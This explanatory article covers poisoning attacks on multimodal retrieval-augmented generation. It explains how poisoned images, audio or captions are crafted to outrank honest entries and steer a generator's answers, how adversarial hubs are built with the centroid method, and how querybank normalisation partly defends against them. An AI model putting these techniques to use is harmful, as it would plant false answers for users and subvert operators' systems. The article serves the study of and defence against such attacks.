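# Poisoning the image and audio collections used by multimodal retrieval-augmented generation

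## How multimodal retrieval-augmented generation works and how it can be poisoned

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches material from an outside collection, called the knowledge base, and passes it to a generative AI model with the user's request. Facebook's AI research group introduced RAG in 2020 (Mu, Hu and colleagues, *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, 2026). Operators use it because a model's own knowledge goes out of date and because a model without sources tends to fill gaps with plausible falsehoods. Multimodal RAG retrieves images, audio or their captions.

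Anyone who can add to the knowledge base can influence the system's answers. A poisoned entry is an item that an attacker adds to change what the system retrieves or generates, without altering the model itself. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 64 papers that mainly describe attacks on RAG systems. In 42 of them, the attack begins with malicious content entering the collection. Most of that work concerns text, and the survey names only three attacks of this kind on multimodal collections.

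### One request from start to finish

*MM-POISONRAG* (Ha, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses the shopping question "What colors are available for chairs from the brand Branch?" as an example. Suppose the knowledge base holds product photographs, each with a caption.

The operator prepares this collection before any customer uses the system. The first step is chunking, which splits long documents into smaller pieces. A neural network called an encoder then turns each piece or picture into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that represents its content. A vector store holds each embedding with a pointer to the original item.

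When the question comes in, an encoder turns it into an embedding $q$ of the same length. The retriever compares $q$ with every stored embedding $d$ by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Some systems use the dot product or Euclidean distance instead, but all three give the same ranking for embeddings scaled to length one. The retriever returns the $k$ highest-ranked entries, called the top-k.

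Many systems then add a reranker, a slower model that examines only the retriever's short list. Ha and colleagues use a multimodal language model, which receives the question, one candidate image with its caption, and a prompt to judge whether the image is relevant. The system ranks the candidates by the probability that the model assigns to the word "Yes". In their setups with a reranker, the retriever passes on five candidates and the reranker keeps one or two, depending on the dataset. The generator, the model that writes the answer, then receives the question and the remaining entries in a single prompt.

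No step in this chain checks whether an entry is true. Cosine similarity measures how closely an entry matches the question's topic, and the reranker is also prompted to judge relevance.

### How encoders come to compare pictures with words

Cosine similarity between a sentence and a photograph is meaningful only if both are embedded in the same space, where a picture of a chair lies near the words for it. CLIP, a family of paired image and text encoders that OpenAI introduced, learns this shared space through contrastive training. OpenAI trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, according to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLAP replaces the image encoder with an audio encoder and typically keeps the same training objective, as Sankaran, Farahbakhsh and Crespi explain in *Few-Shot Contrastive Adaptation for Audio Abuse Detection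 in Low-Resource Indic Languages* (2026).

Training proceeds in batches. A batch of $N$ images with their $N$ captions allows $N^2$ combinations, of which $N$ are right. Write $x_i$ for the embedding of image $i$ and $y_j$ for the embedding of caption $j$, all scaled to length one so that the dot product equals the cosine similarity. The symmetric InfoNCE loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathcal{L}_{I\to T}+\mathcal{L}_{T\to I}\right),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{I\to T}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

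and $\mathcal{L}_{T\to I}$ is the same expression with images and captions swapped. For CLAP, read $x_i$ as the embedding of a recording.

The fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for image $i$ from the batch. The loss falls when the right pair becomes more similar (the numerator) or when the wrong pairs become less similar (the rest of the denominator). Training pushes each image to match its own caption better than any other caption in the batch, and each caption to match its own image better than any other image, so both encoders arrange their inputs by what they depict or describe.

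The temperature $\tau$ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. In CLIP it starts at 0.07 and falls to 0.01 during training. Suppose the right caption has a similarity of 0.30 and a wrong one has 0.25. The right caption's term is about twice as large as the wrong one's at $\tau=0.07$ and about 148 times as large at $\tau=0.01$.

### The modality gap

Even after this training, an image and its caption are not placed close together. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found CLIP's image embeddings in one region of the space and its text embeddings in another, a separation it named the modality gap. On 5,000 captioned photographs, the centres of the two groups were 0.82 apart, on a sphere of radius one. Audio and text embeddings are also separated. *Leveraging Audio-Only Data for Text-Queried Target Sound Extraction* (Saijo, Ebbers and colleagues, 2024) found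 an average similarity of only about 0.4 between recordings and their own captions in two CLAP models, on a dataset that had been part of the models' training.

Such a gap can survive because the loss depends only on differences between similarities. A constant added to every similarity in the batch cancels from the formula's numerator and denominator. At a low temperature, the loss is close to zero once the right caption scores even slightly higher than the wrong ones, so training does little more to bring the right pair closer together.

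Researchers disagree about what causes the gap. Liang and colleagues trace it to random initialisation. An untrained deep network places all its outputs in a narrow cone (in one untrained image network, pairs of embeddings had an average similarity of 0.99). Two networks produce different cones, and contrastive training then keeps them apart. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) instead attributes the gap to contrastive training itself, because the gap was still present at the end of training in a simulation that excluded separate starting cones and other suspected causes.

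Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) went further in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*. They gave two encoders the same architecture and identical starting weights, and fed them differently distorted copies of the same handwritten digits. The embeddings overlapped at the start but separated immediately at a temperature of 0.01. They attribute this to the denominator of the contrastive loss, where every wrong pair combines an output of one encoder with an output of the other, so moving the two sets of embeddings apart shrinks all the wrong terms at once. They find the effect only at low temperatures, such as the one CLIP reaches in training.

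This suggests that initialisation isn't necessary for a gap, though a small network trained on digits can't show how much each cause contributes in CLIP. Other possible causes include mismatched training pairs and captions that leave out much of what an image or recording contains.

Whatever its cause, the gap between text embeddings and those of images or audio gives an attacker room to outrank honest files. If an honest recording scores about 0.4 against a perfect description of itself, no honest file occupies the range between 0.4 and 1, and a doctored file whose embedding crosses into the text region can outrank them all. Ha and colleagues base one of their attacks on this separation between images and queries. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) cites two attempts to narrow the gap after training, both of which found that doing so may worsen performance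 on other tasks. Mager and colleagues reduced the gap without losing retrieval accuracy on a standard image-caption benchmark by including wrong pairs from within one modality in the loss, but that requires training the encoders again.

### What the retriever compares

Multimodal systems differ in which part of an entry they search, and an attacker has to work on that part.

| User's query | Compared with | Part of the entry that sets its rank | Part without effect on rank |
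|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Images | Image | Caption |
| Image and text | Image-text pairs | Both | None |
| Text | Captions | Caption | Image or sound |

Ha and colleagues' system searches images with a text query. The retriever ignores the captions, but the reranker and the generator receive them. An attacker can therefore shape the image so that it ranks at the top and use the caption as the payload, the part of a poisoned entry that steers the generator. The modality gap also matters most in this design, because the retriever always compares text with an image.

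*POISONED-MRAG* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) studies systems in which the user supplies a picture and a question about it, such as a photograph of a building and a request for its name. The entries are also image-text pairs, and a CLIP-based retriever scores each whole pair against the whole query. Because the query and the entries have the same form, an attacker who can guess the user's picture can put it into the poisoned entry.

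Liu and colleagues add that real systems may search only one modality. When a system searches only captions, retrieval becomes ordinary text search, and the retriever returns the accompanying image or audio without examining it. An attacker can then change the ranking without altering any image or audio, and most of what researchers know about poisoning text collections applies.

### A small example

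For example, a knowledge base might hold three photographs, and a user might ask, "What colour is the door of the Harbour Café?" The retriever scores each image against the question. All the scores here are invented.

| Entry | Similarity to the question | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café front with a green door | 0.31 | 1 | 2 |
| Café interior | 0.26 | 2 | 3 |
| Lighthouse in the harbour | 0.14 | 3 | 4 |
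| Added by the attacker: café front with a red door | 0.34 | – | 1 |

If the system retrieves one entry, the generator now receives the red door instead of the green one. A lead of 0.03 was enough because retrieval depends only on how the entries rank. In a collection of three million photographs instead of three, the attacker would still need to outscore only the top few, although a larger collection usually contains higher-scoring entries.

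With $k=2$, the generator receives the photographs of both doors, which give it conflicting evidence. A second poisoned photograph scoring above 0.31 displaces the photograph of the green door from the results, which is one reason attackers in the published experiments often add several entries per question.

Now suppose that the added picture is coloured noise with a blank caption, and that its embedding has a similarity of 0.34. It still ranks first. The generator no longer receives the right photograph, but it also receives nothing that would lead it to answer "red".

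### The two conditions

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, turned this observation into the framework that later multimodal attacks adopted. Their own work concerns text only. The attacker picks $M$ questions $Q_i$ and a false answer $R_i$ for each, and looks for a set $\Gamma$ of texts to add to the knowledge base $\mathcal{D}$ that solves

$$\max_{\Gamma}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{I}\big(\mathrm{LLM}(Q_i;\,\mathcal{E}(Q_i;\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma))=R_i\big)$$

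Here $\mathcal{E}(Q_i;\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma)$ stands for the top-k entries that the retriever returns from the enlarged collection, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the language model gives the false answer and 0 otherwise. An attacker can't solve this directly. The top-k step has no useful gradient, and the attacker in this setting has no access to the language model. Zou and colleagues therefore split the problem into two requirements on each poisoned text $P$:

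- The retrieval condition: $P$ is among the top-k for $Q$.
- The generation condition: the model answers $R$ when $P$ alone is its context.

A poisoned text must be similar enough to the question to be retrieved, and it must also lead the model to the false answer. These requirements can conflict. A copy of the question has almost the highest possible similarity to it but contains no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore write the poisoned text $P$ in two parts, $P=S\oplus I$, where $S$ gets the text retrieved, $I$ supports the false answer, and $\oplus$ joins them end to end. They have GPT-4 write $I$ as a passage of about 30 words, and check that the model gives the false answer when it has $I$ as context. In one of their examples, the passage is a false report that Tim Cook has become the head of OpenAI. The simplest choice for $S$ is the question itself.

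They tested this on Natural Questions, a benchmark with a knowledge base of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. They added five poisoned texts for each of 100 questions, and the retriever returned five passages per question. The table compares this attack with cruder ones to show what happens when one condition fails. The middle column shows the retrieval results, and the right-hand column shows the results for the final answer.

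| What the attacker adds | Poisoned share of the five results | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Random characters optimised for retrieval | 99% | 1% |
| A string optimised only to steer the language model | 0% | 2% |
| The false passage $I$ alone | 48% | 69% |
| Question plus false passage | 96% | 97% |

In the top row, the poisoned texts fill every slot but almost never produce the attacker's answer. The optimised string in the third row never reaches the model.

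The false passage does fairly well here on its own, without any help with retrieval. On HotpotQA, another of the benchmarks, it took 99% of the retrieval slots and produced the false answer every time. In text, a false statement about the right subject often meets the retrieval condition by itself, because the words that mislead the model are also the words that the retriever compares. When the ranking depends on an image and the false statement is in a caption, the attacker may have to meet each condition separately.

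Zou and colleagues call both conditions necessary, which is a little too strong. Testing $P$ alone is a stand-in for the real situation, in which $P$ arrives among other entries: a text could pass the test and lose to honest evidence beside it, or fail it and succeed in company. Liu and colleagues, who carry the conditions over to image-text pairs, state the retrieval condition more strictly than the system requires:

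$$\mathrm{Sim}(f(Q),f(P))>\mathrm{Sim}(f(Q),f(D_i))\quad\text{for every honest entry } D_i$$

Here $f$ is the encoder and Sim is the similarity score. A single poisoned entry enters the top-k if it outranks all but $k-1$ of the other entries. To fill the whole list, several poisoned entries must each outrank every clean entry.

The generation condition also depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants answers to be wrong or missing, but doesn't need a particular wrong answer, can achieve much of this by crowding out legitimate entries. If the system reranks retrieved entries before generation, a poisoned entry has to pass that step too.

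### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the parameters of the model under attack, and a black-box attacker does not. White-box access to an image retriever is powerful because the attacker can compute how each pixel affects the image's similarity to a chosen query, then adjust all the pixels to increase that similarity. A perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, caps the change to any one pixel (or audio sample) so that the file still looks or sounds normal.

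This is plausible because many operators use public encoders. Zou and colleagues cite ChatRTX, an NVIDIA RAG application whose default retriever anyone can download.

The labels "white-box" and "black-box" apply to one component at a time, so success rates are easy to misread. In *PoisonedRAG*, "white-box" refers only to the retriever. The attacker cannot inspect or query the language model, or read the knowledge base. In the "black-box" setting, the attacker cannot even query the retriever. Ha and colleagues include a setting in which the attacker has the parameters of the retriever, reranker and generator. Success rates from that setting and from *PoisonedRAG* therefore apply to attackers with very different access.

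Between these extremes, the attacker prepares the entry on a public surrogate model and hopes that it also works on the hidden one. Ha and colleagues optimise images against CLIP and report that they transfer to other retrievers, including OpenCLIP and SigLIP. Liu and colleagues use a surrogate for the generator. They have GPT-4o revise a misleading description until GPT-4o itself gives the false answer, then try the description on other companies' models. Such transfer is plausible wherever models share training methods and data, but it has to be tested for each pair of models.

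An attacker who knows the model may not know which questions users will ask. The *PoisonedRAG* attacker chooses the target questions in advance and writes a separate set of texts for each. Of the 64 attack papers in the survey by Xu and colleagues, 31 study attacks with broader aims, such as affecting future questions whose wording the attacker can't predict.

### How an entry gets in

These knowledge bases take their content from sources that outsiders can add to or edit. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate from earlier work that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. A system that crawls the web will pick up a page that the attacker hosts. Ha and colleagues imagine a seller who uploads a doctored product photograph or caption so that a shopping assistant recommends the wrong item. An assistant that indexes customers' own uploads gives anyone with an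 account a similar opportunity. If a public dataset is built from such sources, every operator who downloads it also gets the bad entries. Company-internal collections are harder to reach, but an insider can still add a file.

Most published success rates are for entries that the operator has already admitted to the collection. In their main experiments, Zou, Ha and Liu and their colleagues place finished entries straight into a research collection. Their rates therefore don't account for the chance that a moderator rejects the upload, or that the website shrinks and recompresses the picture until a delicate pattern of pixel changes no longer works.

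An outsider who contributes an image is also much weaker than an intruder with write access to the vector store. The outsider supplies a file and the operator's own encoder computes the embedding, so the attacker has to find an image that really does encode to the desired place. An intruder could write any list of numbers into the store, attach it to any content, and delete the honest entry as well. Ha and colleagues rule this out explicitly: their attacker can add a limited number of image-text pairs but cannot alter existing ones. (Editing a Wikipedia page falls somewhere in between, since the new text may replace the old at the next update.)

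Poisoning a model's training data changes the model's parameters, and the attacker has to insert the malicious examples before training. Zou and colleagues note that this is hard when the operator uses a retriever or language model released by a company such as Meta or Google. A poisoned entry in a knowledge base can take effect without a training run, as soon as the operator indexes it, and its direct influence ends when someone deletes it.

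## Adversarial hubs: one image or sound retrieved for thousands of queries

An attacker who writes a poisoned entry for one question has to guess that question in advance. An adversarial hub, which requires no such guess, is an image or sound altered so that its embedding lies close to those of very many unrelated queries. The retriever then returns it for most of what users ask. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) made images that each came first for most of 25,000 test queries. Hubs also form by accident in embedding spaces, and the attack exploits this.

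### Natural hubs

Let $N_k(x)$ be the number of points in a collection that have $x$ among their $k$ nearest neighbours. The average of $N_k$ is always $k$, since every point has exactly $k$ nearest neighbours. In two or three dimensions, most counts stay near that average. In high-dimensional spaces, a few points, called hubs, have very large counts, and many others have counts near zero.

Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, measured this by the skewness of $N_k$, which is 0 for a symmetric distribution and rises as a few points pull away from the rest:

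$$S_{N_k}=\frac{E\big[(N_k-\mu)^3\big]}{\sigma^3}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $N_k$. For 10,000 points drawn uniformly at random from a cube, with $k=5$ and Euclidean distance, the skewness was 0.12 in 3 dimensions, 1.54 in 20 and 5.45 in 100. Across 50 real datasets, the skewness had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of dimensions.

One common explanation is that in high dimensions nearly all points lie at about the same distance from the middle of the cloud. A point slightly nearer the middle is also slightly nearer to almost everything else, and when all distances are nearly equal, a slight advantage puts it on many lists. (Researchers still disagree about the cause.)

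The exception in the simulations was cosine similarity, which produced no marked hubs when the points came from a normal distribution. This is probably because such points surround the origin evenly, so no direction is more central than any other. Caption embeddings, however, cluster in one region, as the modality gap implies, so some directions are more central than others.

Bogolin, Croitoru and colleagues (2021), in *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation*, found natural hubs in four text-to-video search systems, and in one of those systems on four further datasets. Each time, the system returned a few videos extremely often and others never. These hubs crowd out better matches, and the methods for suppressing them are older than the attacks.

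### Earlier attacks on music recommenders

Prinz, Flexer and Widmer (2021) artificially raised play counts on a real music recommender with nearly imperceptible changes to the audio. In *Defending a Music Recommender Against Hubness-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2022) looked for a way to stop this on the recommender of FM4 Soundpark, an Austrian radio station's platform for musicians. The attacker they studied alters a song until it lies near the closest natural hub and so shares the hub's popularity. About 44% of the attempts succeeded, judged by how often the song was recommended.

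Their defence, Mutual Proximity, replaces the distance between two songs with a score for how near each is to the other compared with the rest of the collection. A hub is near many songs, but most of those songs are not especially near the hub compared with the rest of the collection, so its scores fall. This reduced the attack's success rate to below 6%. But methods of this kind compare items pair by pair, so doubling the collection roughly quadruples the work.

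The attack works only if the attacker already knows where the natural hubs are. Zhang and colleagues also consider it incompatible with modern retrieval systems based on neural encoders.

### The centroid method

Zhang and colleagues' attacker needs no natural hub and no view of the collection. The attacker starts from any image or recording $g_c$, such as an advertisement, and gathers a sample $Q_t$ of the kind of queries that users send. In the main experiments 100 queries were enough. The attacker encodes each query, scales the result to length one and takes the average, called the centroid:

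$$c_t=\frac{1}{|Q_t|}\sum_{q\in Q_t}\frac{\theta_1(q)}{\|\theta_1(q)\|}$$

Here $\theta_1$ is the encoder for queries. With $\theta_2$ as the encoder for the collection, the attacker then looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ -\cos\big(\theta_2(g_c+\delta),\,c_t\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

The perturbation budget limits how much the attacker can change the image or sound. The attacker takes 1,000 small steps that raise the similarity, and after each step trims any change that exceeds the budget.

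For images, $\epsilon$ was 16/255, so a colour value on the usual 0 to 255 scale could change by at most 16. For audio, $\epsilon$ was 0.05. If samples range from −1 to 1, as they usually do, that is a twentieth of the maximum amplitude and might well be audible in a quiet recording.

The budget keeps the advertisement recognisable. Zhang and colleagues call such an item a rational hub. A reckless hub is meant only to spoil the search results, so its maker can ignore the budget.

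Aiming at the centroid is more than a convenient guess. For an item whose embedding $g$ has length one, and queries $\hat q_i$ also of length one,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g\cdot\hat q_i \;=\; g\cdot c_t \;=\; \|c_t\|\cos(g,c_t)$$

The left side is the item's average similarity to the sampled queries. Once the attacker has chosen the sample, the length of $c_t$ is fixed, so maximising the cosine with the centroid also maximises that average. The attacker can therefore optimise against one vector instead of a hundred.

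### Why the middle of the queries wins

Whether a high average is enough depends on how well the legitimate items score. Zhang and colleagues measured the relevant averages in ImageBind, an open encoder that maps six modalities into one space.

| Pair | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| A random image and all texts | 0.014 |
| A random text and all other texts | 0.219 |
| A random image and other images | 0.292 |
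| An image and its own caption | 0.311 |
| The adversarial hub and the text queries | 0.392 |
| The centroid and the text queries | 0.454 |

The value for the centroid follows, nearly, from the value for pairs of texts. Write $\bar s$ for the average similarity between two different queries. Multiplying out the square of the centroid's length gives

$$\|c_t\|^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\hat q_i\cdot\hat q_j=\bar s+\frac{1-\bar s}{n}$$

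For large $n$ the last term vanishes. An item exactly in the direction of the centroid has $\cos(g,c_t)=1$, so its average similarity to the queries is $\|c_t\|\approx\sqrt{0.219}=0.468$. The measured value is 0.454. The difference would be explained if the average similarity between texts were 0.206 instead of 0.219.

So a point at the center of the texts is about twice as similar to a typical query as another query is. It also scores higher than the correct image, which averages only 0.311 because of the modality gap. The actual hub averages 0.392, below the centroid's 0.454, because a photograph altered within a limited budget can't reach every point in the space. The ratio of those two scores is the hub's cosine with the centroid, about 0.86. The hub still scores 0.08 higher than the average correct image.

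The gap is essential here. If images scored 0.6 with their own captions, a perfect hub at 0.454 would seldom come first.

The formula also suggests why so few sample queries suffice. The centroid of a random sample of $n$ queries should have a cosine with the centroid of all queries of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\bar s}{\bar s+(1-\bar s)/n}}$$

which is 0.86 for 10 queries, 0.98 for 100 and 0.998 for 1,000. Zhang and colleagues found accordingly that the attack stopped improving much beyond 100.

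Replacing the centroid with the geometric median worked equally well. Replacing it with the medoid, the sampled query closest to the others, cut the share of queries for which the hub ranked first from 85.1% to 11.8%. This is because the medoid is an actual query, and even a fairly central query lies much further from the rest than the middle does, where there are no queries.

### How often the hub comes first

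The main test used the MS COCO benchmark, with 5,000 photographs as the collection and 25,000 captions, five per photograph, as queries. An adversarial hub made with ImageBind was the top result for 21,136 captions. The strongest natural hub was the top result for 102, about twenty times the average of five per photograph.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack with other encoders and other kinds of search, generating 100 hubs for each setting and adding them to the collection one at a time. The encoders included OpenCLIP, an open implementation of CLIP, with two image networks (ViT and RN50), and AudioCLIP, which extends CLIP to sound. All figures below measure retrieval.

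| Search | Encoder | Right item first, no hub | Right item first, with hub | Hub first | Hub in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text to image | ImageBind | 48.4% | 10.9% | 85.1% | 99.0% |
| Text to image | OpenCLIP-ViT | 48.5% | 11.3% | 84.4% | 98.9% |
| Text to image | OpenCLIP-RN50 | 28.3% | 1.4% | 97.6% | 99.7% |
| Text to image | AudioCLIP | 18.8% | 8.8% | 62.0% | 87.5% |
| Text to sound | ImageBind | 10.6% | 7.3% | 52.2% | 81.3% |
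| Text to sound | AudioCLIP | 6.2% | 2.5% | 58.0% | 85.8% |
| Image to image | ImageBind | 59.2% | 55.7% | 5.5% | 87.7% |
| Image to image | OpenCLIP-ViT | 59.5% | 56.6% | 4.1% | 90.7% |
| Image to image | OpenCLIP-RN50 | 22.0% | 20.5% | 20.0% | 77.7% |
| Image to image | AudioCLIP | 12.1% | 11.0% | 13.3% | 66.7% |

A larger budget adds little. With ImageBind and text queries, the hub ranked first for 62.8% of captions at half the default budget and 91.5% at four times the default.

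The harm to legitimate results depends heavily on $k$. With ImageBind, a system that passes on only the first image finds the right one for 48.4% of captions before the attack and 10.9% after it. A system that passes on ten images loses almost nothing, because one hub takes only one of the ten slots. The right image is among the ten for 81.0% of captions before the attack and 79.8% after it.

Zhang and colleagues did not use a generator and leave multimodal RAG to future work, so their figures cover only the retrieval condition. Meeting the generation condition with the same item looks harder, because one payload has to work for thousands of unrelated questions. If a question about a café door retrieves an advertisement for trainers, the advertisement may be useless to the generator, and a reranker that checks relevance has a good chance of discarding it. A universal hub seems best suited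 to displacing the right image when $k$ is 1, or to spreading one message that makes sense in any context. Ha and colleagues' global attack, which uses one poisoned image against every question, does include a reranker and a generator.

### Sound

The audio test used AudioCaps, a collection of sounds with written descriptions, with 816 clips available to search. In one of Zhang and colleagues' illustrations, searches for "A classical concert" and "Soothing jazz tunes" return a slightly altered recording of a barking dog.

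The rates of 52.2% and 58.0% show that the method also works on sound, but both models often failed to retrieve the right clip even before the attack. ImageBind ranked the right clip first for only 10.6% of the captions and AudioCLIP for 6.2%. When the hub took first place for 52.2% of the captions in ImageBind, the share of captions with the right clip first fell by only 3.3 percentage points, because most of the clips that the hub displaced were already wrong.

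A better encoder could make the attack harder by scoring the right clips higher, or leave it about as easy, as with images. The experiments did not include CLAP, so it is unclear which would happen. Results also varied more between starting clips for AudioCLIP (a standard deviation of 13.7 points) than between starting images for ImageBind (6.7 points). Another reason for caution is that the collection was small, as is common in audio research.

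### Searching with a picture

Hubs do much worse when the query is an image. Zhang and colleagues put one photograph of each of 200 bird species in the collection and used 5,724 other photographs of those species as queries. The ImageBind hub ranked first for only 5.5% of those queries.

They conjecture that the modality gap explains this as well. An image query and the right photograph lie in the same region of the space, so a correct match can score far higher than one across the gap. By the square-root rule, an item at the exact center of the image embeddings would have an average similarity of about $\sqrt{0.292}=0.54$ with an image query, which is probably lower than the similarity between two pictures of the same bird species.

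The hub was in the top ten for 87.7% of these queries, so a system that passes on ten images would usually include it. However, ten results are about a twentieth of this collection, which held only 201 items. A hub that is fairly close to everything can reach the top ten much more easily among 201 birds than among a million photographs.

The same caution applies to a test on software from the vector database company Pinecone. Zhang and colleagues took an image-search application from one of Pinecone's tutorials, which uses a version of CLIP that they could not inspect. They prepared the hubs on OpenCLIP-ViT and placed them among the same bird photographs. The hub came first for 7.5% of queries and was among the first five for 31.7%; picking five items at random would include it about 2.5% of the time. The test shows that an attacker can affect a working application without access to its encoder's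 parameters, but the application was a demonstration program loaded with a benchmark, not a live service.

### Hubs for one subject

A universal hub is conspicuous because the same picture keeps turning up in unrelated searches. The attacker can avoid this by averaging only the queries about one subject. Zhang and colleagues defined subjects in two ways, using ImageBind and the COCO captions.

For word-based hubs, the researchers picked 100 words for visible things with ChatGPT's help, then averaged the embeddings of all captions containing each word. For cluster-based hubs, they used a standard algorithm to sort the 25,000 captions into 1,000 groups with similar embeddings, about 25 captions each. A group might include "mountain hiking" and "camping", which have no word in common. The starting images were random, so any connection with the subject was by chance.

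| Type of hub | First, for target queries | Top ten, for target queries | First, for other queries | Top ten, for other queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based | 28.6% | 61.7% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Cluster-based | 100% | 100% | 8.6% | 18.4% |

The perfect score for clusters is partly a result of the test design. The attacker averaged captions from the target group and the test used the same group, so it measured little or no generalisation to unseen captions. These hubs are also not very well hidden, since one that ranks first for 8.6% of 25,000 captions appears in about 2,150 searches, most of them on other subjects.

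A hub aimed at the captions containing a particular word came first for 28.6% of them, which is hard to reconcile with the other results. A universal hub comes first for about 85% of all captions, and so presumably for most of the captions containing a typical word. A hub aimed at just those captions should do better, because their centroid has a higher average similarity to them than any other direction. Zhang and colleagues say the attack works better when the target queries share a meaning, which fits the difference between words and clusters but doesn't explain why aiming at a word works worse than aiming at all captions.

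Subject-specific hubs are the more worrying kind for RAG poisoning. A single false claim about one product or place can be a plausible answer to every question in a narrow group, so the same item has some chance of both being retrieved for those questions and changing the generated answers.

### What the attacker has to know

In all the results so far except the Pinecone test, the attacker has white-box access to the encoder. To test attacks without this access more widely, Zhang and colleagues treated each of their four encoders in turn as hidden and prepared the hub on the other three. This table covers text-to-image search. Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker with no surrogate encoder, who sends 100,000 trial inputs to the hidden encoder and keeps the changes that improve the hub.

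| Hidden encoder | Prepared on the other three: hub first | 100,000 trials: hub first | 100,000 trials: hub in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 76.9% | 0.7% | 15.2% |
| OpenCLIP-ViT | 76.2% | 0.7% | 15.7% |
| AudioCLIP | 0.2% | 4.6% | 22.9% |
| OpenCLIP-RN50 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 23.4% |

The two high figures come from ImageBind and OpenCLIP-ViT, which are closely related. ImageBind keeps OpenCLIP-ViT's core image encoder and adds other modalities, so when either model is hidden, the attacker's surrogates include nearly the same network. The attack barely works between encoders of different designs. By chance alone, the hub would rank first for 0.02% of queries.

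Zhang and colleagues reply that most deployed systems use one of a few encoders, which an attacker could guess. Their argument is reasonable for operators who use a well-known public model. For other operators, judging by the figures, the choice of encoder seems to give considerable protection, at least until someone finds a method that transfers better. The transfer experiments did not cover audio, so it is unknown whether the same is true there.

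The attacker also needs sample queries that resemble the real ones. Zhang and colleagues made universal hubs from the captions of other datasets and tested them on COCO. The hub made from captions of general videos came first for 35.8% of the COCO queries, the one from captions of sounds for 10.6%, and the one from descriptions of birds for 4.8%, all far below 85.1%. These queries are all descriptions, but people tend to ask a RAG system questions, which may have a different centre. An attacker who could write a hundred realistic questions would not face this problem.

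Cluster-based hubs suffered less from the change of dataset. When the attacker had only video captions from the same group as the target queries, the hub still came first for 91.1% of those queries, and with captions of sounds for 96.7%. (The grouping itself used the COCO captions, so this attacker had some help.)

### Querybank normalisation

The most thoroughly tested remedy comes from work on natural hubs. Bogolin and colleagues keep a bank of $N$ typical queries and measure how similar each item is to all of them. An item that resembles every query in the bank is probably a hub, and the system lowers its score accordingly. With $s_q(j)$ for the similarity of item $j$ to the user's query and $p_j(i)$ for its similarity to query $i$ in the bank, the corrected score is

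$$\eta_q(j)=\frac{\exp(\beta\, s_q(j))}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp(\beta\, p_j(i))}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction, and Bogolin and colleagues found that 20 works well.

With the ImageBind averages, this correction puts a universal hub far below the right photograph. The hub has a similarity of about 0.392 to the user's query and to everything in the bank, so its corrected score is roughly $e^{7.84}/(N e^{7.84})=1/N$. The right photograph has a similarity of 0.311 to the user's query but only about 0.014 to the bank, so its score is roughly $e^{6.22}/(N e^{0.28})\approx 380/N$. Using averages for individual similarities is crude, but the margin is wide.

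A bank that doesn't resemble the real queries can make retrieval worse. On a video benchmark, the right result came first for 14.9% of queries without correction, 17.1% with the formula and a suitable bank, and 11.6% with the formula and a bank of film descriptions. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) likewise reports markedly worse retrieval with banks taken from other datasets.

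Bogolin and colleagues therefore applied the formula only when the top result for the user's query also ranked first for at least one query in the bank. Otherwise, they used the plain similarities. With this rule, the rate for the film descriptions stayed at 14.9%. The rule is sensible against accidental hubs, but an attacker's hub escapes correction entirely if it ranks first for no query in the bank.

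Zhang and colleagues tested this version against their own hubs.

| Type of hub and queries | Hub first, no defence | Hub first, with defence | Hub in top ten, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, all queries | 85.1% | 0.0% | 12.2% |
| Word-based, target queries | 28.6% | 22.9% | 53.6% |
| Cluster-based, target queries | 100% | 95.3% | 99.0% |
| Cluster-based, other queries | 8.6% | 0.1% | 7.6% |

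The defence stops universal hubs from ranking first, and the correct photograph again ranks first for 49.7% of captions. It has little effect on cluster-based hubs. A hub aimed at one group in a thousand resembles about one query in a thousand in a representative bank, and so does a genuine photograph of the same subject, so the formula treats them alike. The defence even makes these hubs harder to notice, because it removes them from searches on other subjects but leaves them at the top of the results the attacker is targeting.

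Zhang and colleagues' attacker did not know about the defence or adapt to it, so these rates may flatter it.

They also object to how much computation it takes, because the operator has to recompute the correction for the whole collection after every addition, and a representative bank might need millions or billions of queries. An operator who recomputes it only occasionally leaves new hubs uncorrected until the next round. With a faster variant, which uses only the queries in the bank nearest to each item, the universal hub ranked in the top ten for 45.2% of queries.

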